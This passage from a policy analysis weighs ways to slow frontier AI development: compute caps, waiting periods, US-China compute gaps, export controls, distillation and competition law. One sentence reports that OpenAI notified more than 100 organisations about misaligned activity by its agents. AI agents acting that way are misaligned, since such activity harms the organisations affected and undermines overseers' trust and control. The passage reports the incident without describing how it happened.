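Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capabilities research also depends on what happens to the research compute once the company no longer needs it. In the baseline, it is better to take compute from customers if they would end up with more than about 64% of the total, because they would then benefit greatly from the company finishing sooner. If the research chips are unsuitable for serving customers, finishing sooner is worth less, and it becomes better to take compute from capabilities research.

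At real companies, slowing research may already be the better choice. Gan calculates that it is better once research takes more than 64% of compute, even if customers could use all of it later. At least 73% of one frontier company's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts for 2026. Some of that may not be capabilities research, but the figure suggests that the baseline share of 50% may be too low.

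Gan's equations can also be used to check the estimate for compute caps. If research speed rises with the square root of compute and compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 27 months. That nine-month delay is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, which also includes any slowdown before the takeoff begins.

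### How far to trust the estimates

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them share a source. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Gan took the baseline risk and the length of the takeoff from the project's August example. If the project is wrong about how strongly AI speeds up research, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

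The project also has a position in the debate. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. A finding that Anthropic's measures add little delay supports this view. The finding could still be right, and the explanation for the small effect of the pretraining delay is convincing without the model, but the precise figures deserve more caution.

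Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. Project members' median forecasts for the starting point, fully automated coding, range from 2027 to 2030. Changing one assumption in the project's model gave ronbodkin a 20-month shift, several times the delay from any waiting period Amodei proposed. The comparisons between measures may be more reliable than the dates, since an error in the overall pace affects the path both with and without a rule.

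The models also simplify how companies and governments behave. Gan considers a single regulated company and represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on how late any capability may arrive. The estimates for waiting periods apply if the rule stays in place throughout the takeoff, so a government that suspended it after six months would get only part of the delay.

The measures rank differently if software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it cannot, because better algorithms depend on growing compute for experiments. The paper measures progress by the length of tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this length.

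If the task length would otherwise double every six months, six doublings would take six years instead of three, a longer delay than any of the other estimates. A 15% cap would have a smaller effect, because research compute would drop once and then grow as fast as before. The most effective measure in that case would be slowing data centre construction or the supply of chips. Calero opposes this because it would also hold back useful applications and less capable AI.

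## What happens when one company or country slows alone

Most of these estimates leave out rivals or treat them very simply, but if one company slows down, another may soon reach the same capability. Suppose the leading company would reach it in January and its closest rival in April. If the leader takes two months longer, the capability arrives two months late. If the leader takes six months longer, the rival gets there in April, and the delay is only three months. A company that slows alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead, unless the rival's schedule changes too.

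If the leading company slows down alone, its rival's schedule will probably change. The rival speeds up if customers, staff and investors leave the slower company, and slows down if it was relying on the leader's models and methods.

### What moves to a rival

Customers can move fastest, because a business can often switch to another company's model with small changes to its software. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says that a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

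Investors follow the customers, or move earlier if they expect customers to leave. The rival can then buy more compute. New data centres take years to build, so this matters much more in a long slowdown than in a six-week one.

Researchers may leave too. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that high salaries and plentiful compute draw AI researchers, including many from China, to the United States. A cap on research compute would weaken that attraction. Researchers who leave take their knowledge of promising ideas with them, and a rival can test those ideas while the slower company waits.

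In the example, if all this moves the rival's date from April to March, six months of restraint by the leader delays the capability by only two months. A report described by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory that pauses alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore recommends a pause that starts only if frontier laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

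### How followers slow down with the leader

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models for research. Today's gap between US and Chinese models does not show how large each part is, so it cannot be used to work out what the gap would be if US companies slowed.

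A toy model illustrates why the division matters. Let G be the follower's gap, measured in years of progress at the leader's original pace. The leader advances at rate g, the follower's own research advances at rate h, and copying closes the gap at a rate c:

dG/dt = g − h − cG

A follower gains more from copying when the gap is large, because the leader has more that the follower lacks. Suppose the gap is steady at eight months and the leader then halves its pace.

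| Homegrown share of the follower's original pace | Gap after 16 months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | The follower pulls ahead |
| 50% | 2.9 months | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| 25% | 3.9 months | The gap settles at 2.7 months |

The leader loses much of its lead in every case, but a follower that depends on copying can't overtake it. In the middle row, the follower makes only about 13 months of progress in those 16 months, so the leader's slowdown also slows a country that never agreed to it.

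### How far behind China is

Wang estimates that US companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. In April, Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the lag was several months or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be as long as nine months. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model in early December.

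Benchmark scores can make the gap look much smaller. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best US model was only 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one in March. If these are Elo ratings, which are common in such comparisons, users would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. That difference is small in ordinary conversation, but it may not reflect the gap in long research tasks.

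The gap in compute is larger, though its size depends on what one counts:

- **Data centre capacity, about 2.3 to 1.** Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. Much of this capacity serves ordinary computing.
- **Number of AI chips, about 3 to 1.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives an estimate of 14.3 million American and 4.6 million Chinese accelerators at the end of 2025. This treats a weak chip as equal to a strong one.
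- **Total AI compute, about 7 or 9 to 1.** Wang gives the lower figure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought analysis, gives the higher one.
- **Large individual sites, about 14 to 1.** Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. It has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028.
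- **New chips, about 25 to 1.** Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the total compute that Huawei and Nvidia will produce. This excludes other Chinese chipmakers and imports.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how China can be so short of compute yet only months behind. A Chinese company can put enough chips into one important project to train a competitive model. The shortage instead limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they train at once, and how widely they can deploy them.

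### Whether the US can afford to slow down

Parrack accepts that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks whether it would endanger US national security. The pacing in question would limit research, for example through a compute cap, but leave people free to keep using AI widely. Parrack concludes that the security risk looks acceptable, because the main US advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

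Rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give US companies time to protect their models and algorithms from espionage by other countries, which could quickly erase their lead.

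The central argument is that a leading US company could devote much of its compute to safety and security and still do research at least as fast as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the US company has about 3.5 times as much compute, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their AI systems are equally capable. This is close to assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, the US company could match its counterpart's speed using 29% of its own compute. If it used 57%, or twice its counterpart's total, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety and security.

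The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose would cut the US company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3, slightly more than its 3.5-fold advantage over its Chinese counterpart. By the same square-root rule, the US company's research would then be about 10% slower than the Chinese company's. Because the US company starts with a lead, it could keep a cap this strict for a while without falling behind, but its lead would gradually shrink.

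A 1.9-fold advantage is also hard to reconcile with a lag of only six to nine months. If US companies did research that much faster, they would gain almost 11 months on their rivals every year. Perhaps compute helps research less than Parrack assumes, or Chinese companies might get nearly half of their progress from the United States, which would put them close to the middle row of the toy model. Slowing down is riskier under the first explanation and safer under the second.

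Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, in the economy or in defence. If China spent half of its compute on research and a single American research effort matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If three US companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15.

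One objection Parrack raises is that China might pool its compute in one project while US companies keep competing. Parrack estimates that each US frontier company could still match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. For example, if four companies shared the US total equally, each would need to use 22% of its compute.

Export controls might also fail while the US is slowing down. If the US went from having nine times China's compute to three times, each of the four US companies would need two thirds of its compute to match the same Chinese project. That would leave little compute for pacing unless the companies worked together.

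Finally, the US might lose its lead by accident, perhaps because officials misjudged how far behind China was. If its research were 1.9 times as fast as China's, a US company could make up three months in a little over three. But that speed advantage holds only if both sides have equally capable AI systems. If the Chinese models were better and did more of the research, catching up would take longer and might become impossible. A government that plans to catch up by speeding up again therefore needs frequent, reliable measurements of the gap.

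### How long a slowdown a lead can support

Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. The US lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the US probably needs international coordination. This is compatible with Parrack's argument that the US has room to slow down somewhat. They disagree about how much a slowdown of one or two years would improve safety.

Lifland would use a pause in US research partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If talks failed and China was determined to continue, US companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while the US government tried to slow China. Larsen and Dean expect a compute cap to provide a year, which they say is most likely not enough. They similarly want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as an agreement of the kind MIRI drafted.

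China may not want such an agreement on American terms. Euronews reports that Beijing launched its own international organisation for AI cooperation in July. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. This complicates Parrack's argument, because the large compute advantage that makes slowing alone feasible is also something China would want to reduce before agreeing to slow together.

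### What export controls have achieved

US controls on chip exports show how one country can restrict another's access to an input for AI development. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history, dates the first sweeping controls to October 2022. CSIS describes them as half of a strategy in which the US restricts China's supply of compute while the US and its partners build more of their own.

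Chinese companies found several substitutes for the advanced Nvidia chips they could not import, including renting the same chips remotely in other countries. This remained possible for years after the first controls. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), released a rule against it, which took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power from these chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

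Smuggling was another substitute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the restrictions. That is over five times the capacity Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's flagship site. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap could be servers that travelled through other countries.

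This trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for anything except AI servers. They estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also say Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

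China has also expanded domestic production. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting many of them, with 15,488 in each of its new Atlas clusters. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company cannot yet make enough chips for customers at home. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding production.

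Better algorithms also make up for missing chips, as they would under a compute cap, so Chinese companies can still reach any given capability with the chips they have, but later. This alone doesn't let them catch up, because US companies also improve their algorithms and can copy methods that Chinese companies publish. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a capability out of reach.

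Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much the US lead over China in compute could still grow with stricter enforcement. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the US acts against remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The figures give US compute as a multiple of China's.

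| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, strict enforcement makes the gap 3.4 times as large if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only about 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. In the fast-growth case, domestic chips would have replaced part of the supply that the controls cut off.

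Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry. If he is right, the two policies should not be compared within one column, because each would lead to a different growth rate. If strict controls led to fast growth and transactional ones to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 in both cases, and strict controls would have provided only a few years of greater advantage. Those years could still matter a great deal if AI begins to automate its own research during them. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between the two.

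### Distillation

Chip restrictions do not stop a company from distilling someone else's model. Distillation saves the company much of the trial and error of finding good answers, but it still needs chips and a capable model to start with.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

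Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, argues that the chip controls have worked and that Chinese companies stay close through talent, loopholes and distillation.

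Officials could learn more about how much distillation contributes to the progress of Chinese models by watching what happens when US companies block suspected distillers. If the models kept improving at the same pace, distillation would be a minor cause. Any test is difficult now because chip controls are tightening at the same time, which could also slow Chinese companies.

If a 60-day waiting period still allowed a US company to sell its new model, a rival could distil the model and use the result in research during those 60 days. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think it is relatively easy to fix, so a government could require protections against it before imposing the waiting period.

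### Why companies hesitate, and what competition law allows

US companies face the same problem with one another, and their leads are shorter. The first to slow would risk losing customers and investors. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so even a small loss of confidence could be expensive. A company might accept slower progress if it knew its rivals would do the same, which makes a promise to slow if others do more attractive than slowing alone.

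Conditional promises carry legal risk, however. US competition law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could fall under that ban. A company can usually slow down on its own, but it takes on this risk if it agrees to do so in exchange for a rival's promise.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower progress, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

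Whether AI companies need a competition-law waiver to slow down depends on what they do. OpenAI needs no waiver to test its own models or pause its own training, as it did twice in 2026. An agreement between companies to limit the speed of research is much closer to what competition law forbids, and companies may avoid even useful discussions if they fear a lawsuit.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can issue guidance quickly and could use it to distinguish sharing safety findings from agreeing on release dates. But guidance explains only how officials intend to enforce the law, so it would not stop customers from suing, as these subscribers did. An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from such lawsuits, but a broad one might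 also let them divide up the market in the name of safety.

A law imposing the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its competitors.
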